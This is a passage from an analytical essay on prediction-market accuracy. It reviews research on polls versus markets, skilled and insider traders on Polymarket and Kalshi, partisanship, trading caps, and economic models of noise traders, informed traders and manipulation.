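A later study by Atanasov, Mellers, Tetlock and Jens Witkowski supports the suspicion about order books. Robin Hanson summarizes its results, from 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions over four years, in his Overcoming Bias post *Elite-Only Financial Markets*. Markets that used Hanson's LMSR were more accurate than order-book markets, mainly when there were few traders, and did about as well as polls with the full formula. Part of the polls' advantage in the earlier experiment therefore came from comparing them with order-book markets.

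The researchers considered it more important that accuracy improved by about 14 to 18 percent when they chose the most accurate 2 percent of participants in one year and used only those people's forecasts in later years. This worked in both markets and polls, and it made no difference which of the two they had used to choose the participants. Market earnings and Brier scores from polls seem to be about equally good for identifying skilled forecasters, as long as both are based on a year of questions.

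Hanson accepts that a company could use this method but objects to it for public institutions. Whoever decides who qualifies will face pressure to favor some groups and protect insiders, and contestants might buy winning trades to get in. Hanson therefore recommends that public markets let as many people as possible trade. His concern is that an organizer may have reasons to pass over informed people. *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* supports markets for a different reason, which is that the organizer may not know who is informed.

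Karvetski's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compared forecasts by professional superforecasters with prices on Polymarket, where many traders bet real money, for 25 interest-rate meetings of four central banks. The scores use Brier's original formula, which adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome (a raise, a hold or a cut). The superforecasters averaged 0.102, better than Polymarket's 0.126. They also did better on 76% of the 1,756 daily forecasts.

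Karvetski works for Good Judgment, which sells these forecasts. The sample is also small, at 25 meetings, because the daily forecasts for each meeting all share the same outcome. The panel could also look at Polymarket's prices before forecasting. Even so, the result makes it harder to blame the market's defeat in the tournament entirely on play money. Central bank decisions are also close to ideal for selecting forecasters by track record, because nearly the same question comes up every few weeks.

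### Asking traders what they believe

A poll and a market with different participants may differ in what the participants know as well as in how the forecasts are combined. In the third year of the tournament, the Good Judgment Project avoided this problem by taking both forecasts from the same people. It assigned 535 volunteers to an order-book market on 113 yes-or-no questions. Traders had to state their own probability for the event before they could confirm an order. The researchers then compared the market price at midnight with a combination of the stated beliefs, using a formula whose parameters they had set in advance with data from other forecasters in an earlier year.

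The table uses Brier's original scale, where a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.5, twice its score on the scale used above for yes-or-no events.

| Forecast | Brier score (original scale) |
|---|---|
| Simple mean of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Mean of the most recent 20% | 0.249 |
| Most recent 20%, weighted by past accuracy | 0.217 |
| The same, extremized with a = 2 | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |

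The market price was more accurate than the combined stated beliefs until the formula for combining them took account of forecasters' past accuracy. The beliefs then moved slightly ahead, and extremizing added a little more. The final difference from the price could be chance (p = 0.15), so the result is best treated as a tie. The beliefs needed the first two adjustments, for recency and past accuracy, to match the unadjusted price.

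The average of the price and the combined beliefs was a significantly better forecast than the price alone, and it was better on 85% of the questions. The traders must therefore have known something that their trades had not put into the price. Stated beliefs helped most when the event was months away and when the gap between bids and offers was wide. Prices were better just before a question resolved in a market where that gap was narrow. The researchers checked whether the extra information came from people whose orders had not been filled, but leaving out those people's beliefs made no difference.

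One plausible reason is that a trader who thinks an event has a 70% chance may not buy at 65 cents, or may buy only a few contracts, if the money will be tied up for months. The same trader can state a probability of 70% without tying up any money, which reveals the full difference between their estimate and the price. The play-money setting may have strengthened or weakened this effect, since traders had less to lose but also less to gain.

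The experiment does not prove that a poll could replace the market. The traders could see the latest price and the best bids and offers when they stated their beliefs, so their answers included some of what others had revealed by trading. A poll without a market would lack that information. The traders were also unusually educated and motivated, and had no reason to lie. Traders with real money at stake might prefer to keep their estimates to themselves.

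### Recurring questions and single events

The tournament weakens the argument that a designer can't know who will be informed. On a long series of questions about world politics, past accuracy predicted future accuracy well enough for a poll weighted by track record to match or beat a market. The argument is stronger for a question such as whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl. Earlier forecasts would not have identified the students in Miami who had heard the tip, so such a poll would have given them little or no weight. The market let them move the price as soon as they were willing to bet.

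Polls can use the same kind of self-selection to some extent. Participants choose which questions to answer and when to revise their answers, and someone who has just revised a forecast may have learned something. Atanasov reports that accurate forecasters made frequent, small revisions, and that the project used this habit to judge who would do best on a particular question. Favoring recent forecasts also helps, and it doesn't require track records. In the diluted crowd of 100, suppose the five informed people are among the latest 20 to update. The mean of those 20 is 60%, and extremizing with a = 2 raises it to 69%. But the same rule would have favored people who had just heard the false rumor about Wahlberg.

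The experiments randomly assigned people to trade or answer a poll. This made the comparison between methods fair, but it meant the experiments could not measure how well markets attract informed people. In an open market, someone who hears a valuable tip can join that day and profit from it. The same person has much less reason to answer a single question in a poll that ranks people over a whole season.

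## Who moves prices in practice: evidence from trading records

The forecasting tournaments compared whole markets with whole polls, so they did not show which traders made the prices accurate. Trading records can help because an exchange stores each order with the account that placed it. Researchers can then check whether a trade made the price more accurate, and whether the same accounts do so repeatedly.

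### The marginal trader

The idea that a few traders set the price comes from the Iowa Presidential Stock Market, which economists at the University of Iowa opened in June 1988. Its 192 traders, all members of the university, invested $4,967, or roughly $25 each (Forsythe, Nelson and colleagues, 1992, *Anatomy of an Experimental Political Stock Market*). A share in a candidate paid $2.50 times the candidate's percentage of the popular vote, so a price of $1.35 was a forecast of 54%. The market's final forecast of George Bush's margin of victory was off by less than one percentage point.

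The traders were neither representative nor impartial. In September, 46% of those surveyed were Republicans, compared with 31% in a national poll that week, and 71% were men. Forsythe and colleagues also found substantial judgment bias, in which traders' political preferences influenced how they saw the race and how they traded. The researchers inferred that the average trader was biased, but that the price depended on "marginal traders", who were relatively free of bias and regularly bought and sold close to the market price.

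Marginal traders can hold the price against a biased majority only until they run out of shares or cash. The definition of a marginal trader is also nearly circular, since someone who regularly trades near the market price cannot disagree with it much. Forsythe and two coauthors (1999) later acknowledged that they could not test the marginal-trader idea directly with their field data.

In *Peering into the Black Box*, Gruca and Rietz (2023) looked more closely at a later Iowa market, on the 2020 presidential election, which had 355 active traders. They looked for mistakes that don't depend on anyone's opinion of the candidates. Suppose a Biden contract costs 80 cents and someone is bidding 22 cents for a Trump contract. A trader can buy one of each from the exchange for $1 and sell the Trump contract, which leaves a Biden contract for 78 cents, so paying 80 cents is a mistake whatever Biden's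 chances are.

Orders that set prices, by waiting in the book until someone accepted them, were more rational in this sense and more profitable on average than other orders that traded. Oliven and Rietz had earlier reported large differences in mistake rates between two types of Iowa trader in *Suckers Are Born but Markets Are Made* (2004). But Gruca and Rietz found that the same person often traded rationally at some times and not at others, so being a marginal trader may not be a fixed trait.

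One trader in the 2020 market made 4,544 transactions to exploit moments when the two contracts' prices did not add up to $1. This required arithmetic but no view of who would win. The trader earned a total of $186.52, less than a cent per pair of contracts, and the trades generally kept the sum of the prices within a tenth of a cent of $1.

On October 15, 2020, another trader spent $512 in 20 minutes and pushed the Biden contract from 78.2 to 85.0 cents. Within two hours, somebody was offering it at 77.7 cents. A ranking of traders by how far they moved the price would put this buyer near the top, so a useful test must also check whether the price moved in the right direction.

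### Traders who push the price back

*Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* runs such a test on Almanis, the play-point market with an LMSR and b = 150. From December 2015 to May 2017, its 2,770 users competed for about $105,000 in prizes. The researchers did not know who was informed, so they looked for people who traded as Kyle's insider would, buying when the price was below their own estimate and selling when it was above.

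Nobody on Almanis had to state an estimate, but in an LMSR the price at which a trader stopped buying or selling is a rough guide to it. For each trader in each market, the researchers fitted the equation

Δp = α + β(p₀ − p_last)

where p_last is the price at which the trader stopped last time, p₀ is the price just before the next trade, and Δp is how far that trade moves the price. Suppose a trader stops at 70 cents. If the price then falls to 60, the trader raises it by 10, and if it rises to 75, the trader lowers it by 5. For this trader β is −1. The study calls a trader "price-sensitive" if β is negative with a t-statistic below −1.65, the usual threshold for a one-sided test at the 5% level.

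A negative β does not prove that the trader knows anything. A fan who always pushes the price back to 90 cents also has a β of −1, even if the right price is 30 cents. The threshold is also loose for people who trade rarely. With four trades, the regression has only three points to fit, and chance alone produces a t-statistic below −1.65 about 17% of the time.

The researchers therefore compared the price before and after each trade with the eventual outcome. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random price from a market that resolved YES is higher than a random price from one that resolved NO. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ordering. Like resolution in the Brier score, AUC measures how well prices separate likely events from unlikely ones. The researchers did not use outcomes to choose the flagged traders, so if these traders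 were just stubborn fans, there would be no reason to expect their trades to raise the AUC.

| Traders in the market | Trades by flagged traders | Change in AUC | Trades by everyone else | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 33 | 3,190 | +0.037 | 13,357 | +0.003 |
| 34 to 60 | 4,418 | +0.035 | 10,708 | −0.010 |
| 61 to 217 | 6,114 | +0.037 | 9,684 | −0.019 |

Flagged traders made 29% of the trades, and their trades put about 37 more pairs of prices in the right order for every 1,000 pairs (a gain of 0.037). Everyone else's trades made the order worse, except in the smallest markets, where the change could be due to chance. Both effects were stronger for trades that moved the price farther. Unflagged trades did the most harm in the markets with the most participants.

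This is good evidence that the flagged traders' trades made the price more accurate, but weaker evidence of why. According to the study, they tended to trade when the price was markedly less accurate than usual. Someone who knew nothing about the event but traded against every price change would also improve the price whenever the change was noise.

The researchers then counted the flagged traders in 152 markets, excluding the quiet period at the end of each market, when the outcome was often already obvious. The average market had 3.06 flagged traders, or 7.3% of its participants.

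| Flagged traders in the market | Share of the 152 markets |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14.5% |
| 1 | 19.1% |
| 2 | 21.2% |
| 3 | 13.8% |
| 4 | 11.2% |
| 5 or more | 20.2% |

The 7.3% figure may understate the size of the minority, because the regression requires at least three trades per person. In the median market, the method flagged a third of those who traded that often.

Over the last two weeks of active trading, prices had a higher AUC in markets with two or more flagged traders than in markets with one or none. This fits the prediction that competition between informed traders speeds up price discovery. However, markets with two or three flagged traders seemed to do slightly better than those with four or more. The authors' explanation is that a market can have many traders who repeatedly correct its price only if the price keeps going wrong.

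The researchers repeated both tests on four sets of science-replication markets, using data the method's designers had not seen when they developed it. Flagged traders again improved prices. But markets with more flagged traders had less informative prices, the reverse of the earlier result. The researchers argue that prices in many of these markets became accurate so quickly that informed traders had nothing left to correct, and so left no pattern for the regression to detect. The tight budgets in those markets added to the problem.

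This explanation is plausible, but it weakens the original finding. If a market with no flagged traders may contain either no informed traders or many, the theory fits a positive relationship, a negative one or none. The comparison of trades before and after is therefore stronger evidence.

Six of the paper's nine authors worked for Dysrupt Labs, the company that ran Almanis, and other researchers need the company's permission to use the Almanis data. The company had an interest in finding that markets identify informed people without an operator's help. The replication data are public, so that part of the result is easier to check.

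### Skill and luck on Polymarket

Almanis was tiny compared with Polymarket, where every trade is visible on a public blockchain. Gomez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Theis Ingerslev Jensen and Howard Kung studied Polymarket's complete trading record from 2023 to 2025, which covers 1.72 million accounts and 210,322 markets. With so many accounts, thousands will have impressive profits by luck. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) explains how the four researchers tried to separate lucky accounts from skilled ones.

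For each account, the economists kept the events, prices, quantities and timing of all trades the same, but chose at random whether the account had bought or sold. All trades on the same event changed direction together, so a person who bet on Trump in several related markets counted as having made one decision. They repeated this 10,000 times and compared the account's real profit with the simulated profits.

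| Group | Share of accounts | Real result compared with the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled winners | 3.14% | In the top 5% |
| Lucky winners | 29.0% | A profit, but not in the top 5% |
| Unlucky losers | 61.4% | A loss, but not in the bottom 5% |
| Unskilled losers | 6.4% | In the bottom 5% |
| Market makers | 0.1% | Classified separately by how they post offers |

An account that traded on a single event cannot pass the test, however much it won, because half of the simulations reproduce its real result. An account needs at least five events to get the probability below 5%, and with only five it must have traded in the right direction on all of them, since (1/2)⁵ is about 3%. The main analysis covers accounts that traded on at least ten events.

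Skilled winners and market makers together took more than 30% of all gains, and lucky winners took most of the rest. When the economists split the events into two samples, 44% of the accounts that passed the test for skill in one also passed in the other, compared with about 10% in studies of mutual fund managers. According to ChainCatcher's *3.14% of Polymarket players contribute over 30% of the profits*, about 60% of the lucky winners lost money in the second sample.

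If accounts had chosen their direction by tossing a coin, only about 5% would have passed a second time. But an account without skill could pass more often by backing favorites. Suppose it buys one contract at 90 cents in each of ten fairly priced events. On average it makes nothing, but it has a 35% chance of winning all ten bets. No other combination of directions could then have done better, so it passes the test as Nechepurenko describes it. It has a 35% chance of passing again in the next ten events. With a record of twenty events, the chance of winning every bet falls to 12%, but a habit of backing favorites could still account for part of the 44%.

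The skilled accounts' net purchases predicted both the final outcome and the next price change. The second result is harder to explain in this way, because buying fairly priced favorites would not predict price changes. Gomez-Cram adds that these accounts react to news as soon as it arrives and make prices more accurate throughout a market's life, while the majority generate most of the volume without improving accuracy.

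Akey, Grégoire and colleagues are more doubtful about skill. They analyzed 588 million Polymarket trades and found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. Performance persisted modestly from month to month, but they caution that this may come from sample selection. For example, people who lose money may stop trading, so those with long records may not be typical. Successful traders mostly posted offers and waited for others to accept them, while unsuccessful ones accepted existing offers. Some apparent forecasting ability may therefore be skill at setting prices for other people.

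The skilled group also includes traders with different kinds of knowledge. Sports and politics each account for a little over a third of Polymarket's volume, and crypto for about a fifth. Nechepurenko points out that the test cannot distinguish someone who reads basketball injury reports quickly from a weather modeler or an official with secret information. He wants separate results for each subject, though an account that trades in several subjects might then have too few events in any one of them to pass the test.

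### Whether 54,000 accounts are a small minority

Three percent amounts to 54,477 accounts, nearly 20 times the number of people who ever joined Almanis, so a defender of the wisdom of the crowd could reply that these accounts are themselves a large crowd. The percentage is low partly because the 1.72 million accounts include those that traded on too few events to pass.

However, the number of skilled accounts in each market matters more than the total. If each had traded in only ten markets, the average market would have had 2.6 of them. The real average must be higher, because each traded in at least ten events and one event can have several markets. Popular contracts surely attract far more skilled accounts than obscure ones. But no market has all 54,477, and in Kyle's model four well-informed competitors are enough to put 80% of their information into the price in a single round. The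 objection does rule out the idea that the same few experts correct every price on Polymarket. The skilled accounts are probably many people with different specialties, each active in a small part of the exchange.

The people who move prices may be fewer than the accounts they trade through. Pew Research Center (2026), which sampled 16,836 Polymarket accounts, warns that some individuals may run more than one. During the 2024 presidential campaign, a single trader used several accounts to build a position on Trump reported at more than $30 million. A count of accounts includes such a trader several times, and splitting one person's trading record across accounts makes skill harder to detect.

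A trade can also predict a price change without causing it. Suppose a star player's injury becomes public, and a skilled account sells five seconds before hundreds of others do. The price falls sharply just after the account's trade, but it would have fallen five seconds later anyway. Trading records don't show what the price would have done without that trade. A trader contributes much more to the price when they know something that nobody else is about to learn.

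### Insiders who trade once

The test for skill misses people with a single valuable secret, so Gomez-Cram and colleagues used a separate rule to find suspected insiders. It selects accounts that were opened within seven days before an event, traded only on that event, and stopped trading once it was settled. Each account must also have traded at least $1,000 and made a profit of at least $1,000. The rule picked out 1,950 accounts, with a median profit of $2,758 and a mean of $15,013.

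They developed the rule from trading on the removal of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, whom US forces captured on January 3, 2026. Three new accounts had bought contracts on his removal and made $626,484 in total. In April 2026, federal prosecutors charged Gannon Van Dyke, an Army master sergeant involved in planning the operation, with using classified information to make about $409,881 on Polymarket. One of the three accounts had made $409,882, and Nechepurenko notes the match but does not claim to have proved that the account was Van Dyke's. The test for skill classed all three accounts as lucky winners.

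Many of the other 1,947 accounts may belong to people who had no inside information. Nechepurenko says they could be newcomers who placed one bet on a famous event, people who opened accounts to collect promotional rewards, or regular traders who use a new account for each event to protect their privacy. Researchers have not checked the list of accounts against known cases of insider trading, so nobody knows how many insiders are on it.

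The suspected insiders' net purchases predicted final outcomes (t = 8.65) more strongly than the next price change (t = 2.54). Part of this predictive power comes from the rule used to identify them. It requires a profit of $1,000, so it selects accounts that turned out to be right, and any group of winners will appear to have predicted the result.

Their trading volume did not significantly reduce the error in prices, which makes sense because a large profit requires a price that is still wrong. The account with the $409,882 profit traded only $33,933. If it held its contracts until they paid out, it bought them at an average of about 8 cents. If its first purchases had pushed the price to 90 cents, it would have made very little on the rest. A trader's profit is therefore a poor measure of how much the trader improved the price. Akey and colleagues think insider trading is unlikely to explain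 the largest winners on Polymarket.

### Kalshi's unrepresentative traders

Most traders in an election market have political preferences, and during the 2024 campaign critics argued that these preferences were distorting prices. Prediction markets gave Trump a higher chance than the leading poll-based models did, and their users were mostly young men. Crane and Strumpf (2026) tested the argument in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, using anonymized Kalshi records of $338 million in purchases from October 4, when the exchange first listed election contracts, to election day.

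As critics had said, Kalshi's election traders skewed male and young. About 86% were men, and just over half were under 30, compared with a fifth of adult citizens. But their home zip codes, weighted by trading volume, voted only 28% Republican. A price that reflected local politics would have favored Harris, but 60% of the money went to Republican positions.

To measure how local politics influenced traders, Crane and Strumpf counted each trader as partly Republican and partly Democratic, based on how their zip code voted. A trader in a zip code that voted 80% for Trump counted as 0.8 of a Republican and 0.2 of a Democrat. They then compared the shares of money that the two weighted groups placed on Republican positions. The table gives the difference as the partisan gap.

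| Trades per user | Share of users | Share of gross volume | Purchases on Republican side | Partisan gap (points) | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | 27.7% | 6.8 | −55.9% |
| 2 to 10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | 53.4% | 6.9 | −9.6% |
| 11 to 100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | 53.5% | 4.5 | −9.5% |
| 101 to 5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | 60.7% | −0.2 (all over 100) | −1.6% |
| Over 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | 65.9% | −0.2 (all over 100) | +1.5% |

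The gap disappears among traders with more than 100 trades. Most zip codes are politically mixed, which makes the gaps look small, so Crane and Strumpf also compared places that voted more than 75% for one party. The gap there was 31 points for people who traded once, 37 for those with two to ten trades, and −2.5 for those with more than 100. The last figure could easily be due to chance. The returns are less informative because anyone who bet on Trump made money in 2024, whether or not the price was fair.

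Crane and Strumpf conclude that people trading for profit set the price, as the marginal-trader hypothesis predicts. They infer this mainly from volume, not from the price impact of each group's trades. Traders with more than 100 trades had 93% of gross volume but made only 63% of the purchases of contracts tied to a party, and 55% of the purchases of the two main presidential contracts. Casual traders therefore put in much more of the money than gross volume suggests. Still, the partisan gap across all users, weighted by dollars, was only 0.6 points, so local politics had little overall effect on the direction of trading.

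Another explanation for the heavy traders' neutrality is that about four fifths of their volume came from people who held positions on both sides of the presidential contracts, often because they were posting offers to buy and sell. Such positions reflect little opinion about who would win. Among heavy traders who bet mostly on one side, a partisan gap of 4.8 points remained, and it was 20 points in the politically uniform zip codes. Trading a lot does not seem to have removed people's bias when they took a view on the winner.

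The most active traders also showed no sign of having information that the price didn't already reflect. On the main contracts, those with more than 5,000 trades paid an average of 51.8 cents, and 50.8% of their purchases won. Heavy traders who bet on one side did much better, winning 59.6% of purchases at an average of 51 cents, but one election cannot show whether they were informed or lucky. The Kalshi data are good evidence that the people handling most of the volume were not trading on their politics, but they do not show who had better information about the election.

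That information may have entered prices elsewhere first. Kalshi's price closely followed those on Polymarket, on the Betfair betting exchange and at British bookmakers. A trader who kept Kalshi in line with the others would have made its price more accurate without adding new information. Crane and Strumpf accept that they cannot tell from one exchange's data where the price was first discovered.

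### Accuracy, and the House districts where a model won

In the last month of the campaign, Kalshi's prices had lower Brier scores than the poll-based models for the presidency, the battleground states and the Senate, but not for the House.

| Forecaster | Presidency | 7 battleground states | 19 Senate races | 24 House districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.090 | 0.229 (16 districts) |
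| PredictIt | 0.219 | – | – | – |
| Silver Bulletin | 0.241 | – | – | – |
| FiveThirtyEight | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.094 | 0.192 |
| The Economist | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.108 | – |

The presidential result is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends on a single event. Kalshi gave Trump about a 57% chance of winning, and the models gave him about 50%. If Harris had won, Kalshi would have scored about 0.32, worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast scores either way. The state results add little independent evidence because the same national swing affected all of them. In the Senate races, the difference between Kalshi and FiveThirtyEight was negligible.

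In the House districts, FiveThirtyEight's model beat Kalshi in 20 of 24 contests. Kalshi had opened these markets only six days before the election, and they attracted $236,000 in total, or less than $10,000 per district, compared with $168 million for the presidential contracts. A trader who had bought one contract in each district every day, on the side the model favored, would have earned 58 cents per dollar. The model also beat Kalshi in predicting which party would control the House, though that market attracted $424,000.

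FiveThirtyEight published its forecasts, so anyone could get the better information for free, but too few people seem to have thought a few thousand dollars was worth the time it took to trade on it. This fits the view that prices improve only when informed people have a reason to trade, but Crane and Strumpf warn that the sample is too small to separate the effect of thin trading from a bad week. These markets probably also had few traders of any kind, so we cannot tell from them whether a larger crowd or larger profits for informed traders would have made prices more accurate.

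### What happens when an exchange caps each trader

PredictIt, a small US exchange, limited each trader to $850 per contract. A cap like this reduces the influence of wealthy partisans, but it also stops an informed trader from buying more when the price is badly wrong.

Crane and Strumpf examined 962 people who traded on the 2016 race between Trump and Hillary Clinton on PredictIt. Registered Republicans placed 58% of their shares on Trump and registered Democrats 36%, a gap of 22 points. Crane and Strumpf consider this stronger partisanship than on Kalshi and attribute it partly to the cap. But the PredictIt measure uses each trader's own registration while the Kalshi measure uses the votes of neighbors, so the two are not really comparable. The gap was even larger among casual Kalshi traders in politically uniform zip codes. Only 239 of the PredictIt traders were registered with a major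 party, and they held less than a quarter of the shares. People who had donated to Clinton bought more Trump contracts than otherwise similar traders, which Crane and Strumpf interpret as insurance against a result they feared.

Prices from 2024 make a better comparison, because several exchanges were trading the same election at the same time. In the last month, PredictIt gave Trump an average chance of 53%, while exchanges without its $850 cap gave him 57% to 60%. Unlike the Brier scores, this difference does not depend on who won. A trader could have bought Trump at 53 cents on PredictIt and sold at 57 on Kalshi for a nearly certain profit. But $850 buys about 1,600 contracts at 53 cents, so each trader could have made at most about $64 before fees. Closing the gap would have taken many people making the same trade. PredictIt's high fees would also have discouraged these trades, so the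 comparison cannot separate their effect from that of the cap.

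## What additional uninformed traders do to the price

Informed traders need a reason to correct a price, and the possible profit can be small. On PredictIt in 2024, a trader who saw that Trump contracts were priced four cents too low could make only about $64 by correcting the price. Unless an operator subsidizes the market, any profit informed traders make comes from other traders. Additional uninformed traders can therefore make the price more accurate as well as less accurate. Their orders push the price away from the right level, but the money they lose gives informed traders a reason to correct it.

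### Why informed traders would barely trade with each other

Suppose Ann and Ben both give a bill a 50% chance of passing. Each then reads a different report that is right 80% of the time. Ann's report predicts that the bill will pass, so on that evidence alone she would put the chance at 80%. Ben's predicts that it will fail, so he would put the chance at 20%. If Ann buys a contract from Ben at 50 cents, each seems to make an expected profit of 30 cents. But Ben can infer from Ann's wish to buy that her report was favorable, and Ann can infer from his wish to sell that his was unfavorable. Once they do, the reports cancel out, both return to 50%, and neither has a reason to trade.

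Milgrom and Stokey (1982) proved a general version of this result, now known as the no-trade theorem, in *Information, trade and common knowledge*. If rational, risk-averse traders have made every worthwhile exchange before any private information arrives, that information alone can never lead them to agree on a trade.

In a bet, one side's gain is the other's loss, so their average gains across all the situations in which both would accept add up to zero. A rational trader accepts only if the bet is worthwhile given that the other side has accepted too, so neither average can be negative. Both must therefore be zero, and a risk-averse person turns down a gamble with an average gain of zero.

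People do trade on prediction markets, so some of them must violate the theorem's assumptions. They may enjoy betting, want insurance against the outcome, or trust their own opinion without asking why someone is willing to take the other side. An automated market maker such as the LMSR also violates the assumptions, because its operator accepts an expected loss.

The price can still be accurate under the theorem. Milgrom and Stokey show that there is always an equilibrium in which price changes fully reveal what traders know, even though nobody profits from knowing it. The lack of profit doesn't matter if the information was free, but nobody would have paid for information they couldn't profit from.

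### Who pays for information

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that if prices reflected all information, traders who paid to collect it would earn nothing from it and would stop. Prices must therefore stay inaccurate enough for the traders who correct them to cover what they spent on information, and someone else must lose the money these traders earn.

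The profit formula for competing insiders can be used to calculate how many people will pay to become informed. If N insiders all know the same thing, each earns s_u s_v/((N + 1)√N) on average, before paying for the information. Suppose that s_v is 20 cents, s_u is 1,000 contracts, and the information, perhaps a set of data, costs $20. With four insiders, each earns $20, which just covers the cost. A fifth insider would reduce everyone's earnings to $14.91, so only four enter, and the price leaves a fifth of the uncertainty unresolved.

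Suppose noise traders act independently and each one's order has a standard deviation of 10 contracts. Together, 10,000 of them produce an s_u of 1,000. Because independent orders partly cancel, quadrupling the crowd to 40,000 only doubles s_u. Six insiders can then earn $23.33 each, but with a seventh, each would earn only $18.90. Six therefore enter, and one-seventh of the uncertainty remains.

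| Noise traders | s_u (contracts) | Insiders who enter | Average profit of each, before the $20 cost | Uncertainty left in the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | – | 100% |
| 400 | 200 | 1 | $20.00 | 50% |
| 2,500 | 500 | 2 | $23.57 | 33% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 4 | $20.00 | 20% |
| 40,000 | 2,000 | 6 | $23.33 | 14% |
| 160,000 | 4,000 | 11 | $20.10 | 8% |

The first few hundred noise traders matter most, because without them nobody would buy the information. After that, adding more improves the price slowly. Halving the remaining uncertainty takes roughly eight times as many noise traders, and going from 10,000 to 40,000 improves the expected Brier score only from 0.218 to 0.216. Halving the cost of the information to $10 would improve the score just as much. But each noise trader loses less in the larger crowd, on average about a third of a cent, compared with 0.8 cents in the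 crowd of 10,000.

In this calculation, a larger crowd improves the price only because the money it loses pays for more insiders. If the number of insiders is fixed, the price removes the same share of the uncertainty regardless of the amount of noise trading. If nobody can research the question, there are no insiders, and the price is uninformative however large the crowd is.

Noise traders also choose which questions they subsidize. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) reports that sports make up roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume, and that sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections together make up over 80% of Polymarket's. The author had long hoped that more bettors would make the markets more accurate, but finds that the vast majority of bets are on questions unlikely to produce useful information.

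*Optimal Liquidity Provision for Decision Makers* (Tetlock and Hahn, 2007) shows that a decision maker who can learn from the price of an illiquid market will choose to subsidize trading in it. The subsidy replaces noise traders' losses as the source of informed traders' profits. It makes society better off on average, though it is smaller than would be best for everyone.

### Size, proportions and the cost of information

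Some uninformed traders try to infer what others know from the price, so they don't behave like noise traders. *Information, Market Power and Welfare* (Lou and Rahi, 2021) models a market that has such traders and no noise traders. The traders belong to groups that value the asset differently, for example because they have different risks to insure. Some members of each group know what the asset is worth to them, and the rest try to infer it from the price. For each group, the other groups' trades act as noise.

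In equilibrium, the price is proportional to a sum of the groups' values, each weighted by the group's number of informed traders. Suppose one group has 30 informed traders, another has 10, and the two groups' values are unrelated. The price then removes 30²/(30² + 10²), or 90%, of the uncertainty about the first group's value. With 300 and 100 informed traders it still removes 90%, and with equal numbers it removes 50%. The price's informativeness therefore depends on how the informed traders are divided among the groups, not on the size of the market.

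Adding uninformed traders does not change these percentages. They can make the market deeper, but informed traders in every group take advantage of this equally, so the mix of information in the price stays the same. Kyle found in a 1989 model that more uninformed traders make the price more informative. Lou and Rahi trace the difference to his assumption that the amount of noise trading stays fixed while informed traders respond to the deeper market. Their result applies better to contracts on inflation or interest rates than to a contract on a Super Bowl guest, whose payout is worth the same to almost everyone.

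In another model, the result depends on whether information is cheap enough, and it can change suddenly. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2026), in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, study traders who each know part of the answer, take turns trading with an automated market maker, and can buy more information before each trade. The price can get stuck at the wrong level. Suppose two people each see one of two coin tosses, and a contract pays $1 if the tosses match. Whatever they have seen, both think the chance of a match is 50%, so neither has a reason to move the price from 50 cents, although together they know the answer.

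If information is cheap enough, some trader will find it worth buying whenever the price is stuck at the wrong value, so the price can settle only at the true value. A small fall in the cost of information can therefore turn a market that might fail into one that succeeds in every equilibrium. By contrast, the traders' average opinion improves only gradually as the cost falls.

This guarantee covers contracts that pay a different amount in every possible situation, and a yes-or-no contract does not. If at least two situations lead to each answer, as with the coins, the price may get stuck at the wrong value however cheap information becomes. But the remaining error can be small. Suppose the market maker pays traders for reducing the squared error, and it costs one cent to learn the other toss. At a price of 50 cents, the information is worth 25 cents, so somebody will buy it. Traders will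 stop buying it only when they are already about 99% sure.

### When informed traders cannot keep up

The entry calculation assumes that informed traders bet more when there is more noise. Suppose instead that caution or a shortage of money keeps each of the four insiders at their original 25 contracts for each cent of mispricing. If the crowd quadruples and nobody else becomes informed, the insiders' orders make up a smaller share of the order flow, and the uncertainty left in the price rises from 20% to 50%. With 16 times the original crowd, it rises to 80%.

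New informed traders can restore the price's accuracy. After the crowd quadruples, each of the four insiders earns an average of $50 from information that costs $20. If four equally cautious people join them, the price again removes 80% of the uncertainty and everyone's earnings fall back to $20. The larger crowd's losses then fund twice as many informed traders, but the price is no more accurate than it was before the crowd grew. If the question depends on a private tip, there may not be four more people who know it.

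If noise traders share a bias and rational traders don't fully offset it, the busiest markets may have the worst prices. Tetlock (2008), in *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency*, connects this possibility to research on limits to arbitrage, the obstacles that keep rational traders from betting heavily against noise traders.

### Manipulators as noise traders

Some people trade to change the price, such as supporters who want their candidate to look like a winner. In an Overcoming Bias post, *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson argues that such people are essentially noise traders, because their trades are unrelated to what the contract is worth. He expects that a real-money market open to nearly everyone will become more accurate when traders know that more wealthy interests want to manipulate it.

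*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) uses a Kyle-style model in which the other traders are unsure what price the manipulator wants. The manipulator's average target has no effect on the price. Greater uncertainty about the target can make the price more accurate, because traders then gain more from becoming informed.

To apply a simplified version to the running example, suppose everyone expects a manipulator to buy about 5,000 contracts, with a standard deviation of 1,732. Market makers subtract 5,000 from the order flow before they set the price, so the expected part of the purchase doesn't move the price. The unpredictable part adds to the noise and raises s_u from 1,000 contracts to 2,000. This has the same effect as adding 30,000 noise traders, and six insiders enter instead of four.

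The result depends on people expecting the manipulation. If the market makers suspect nothing, a purchase of only 1,250 contracts raises the price by 10 cents, and in a single round of trading nobody can correct it. Even with many rounds, the error remains unless someone recognizes it and finds it worth trading on.

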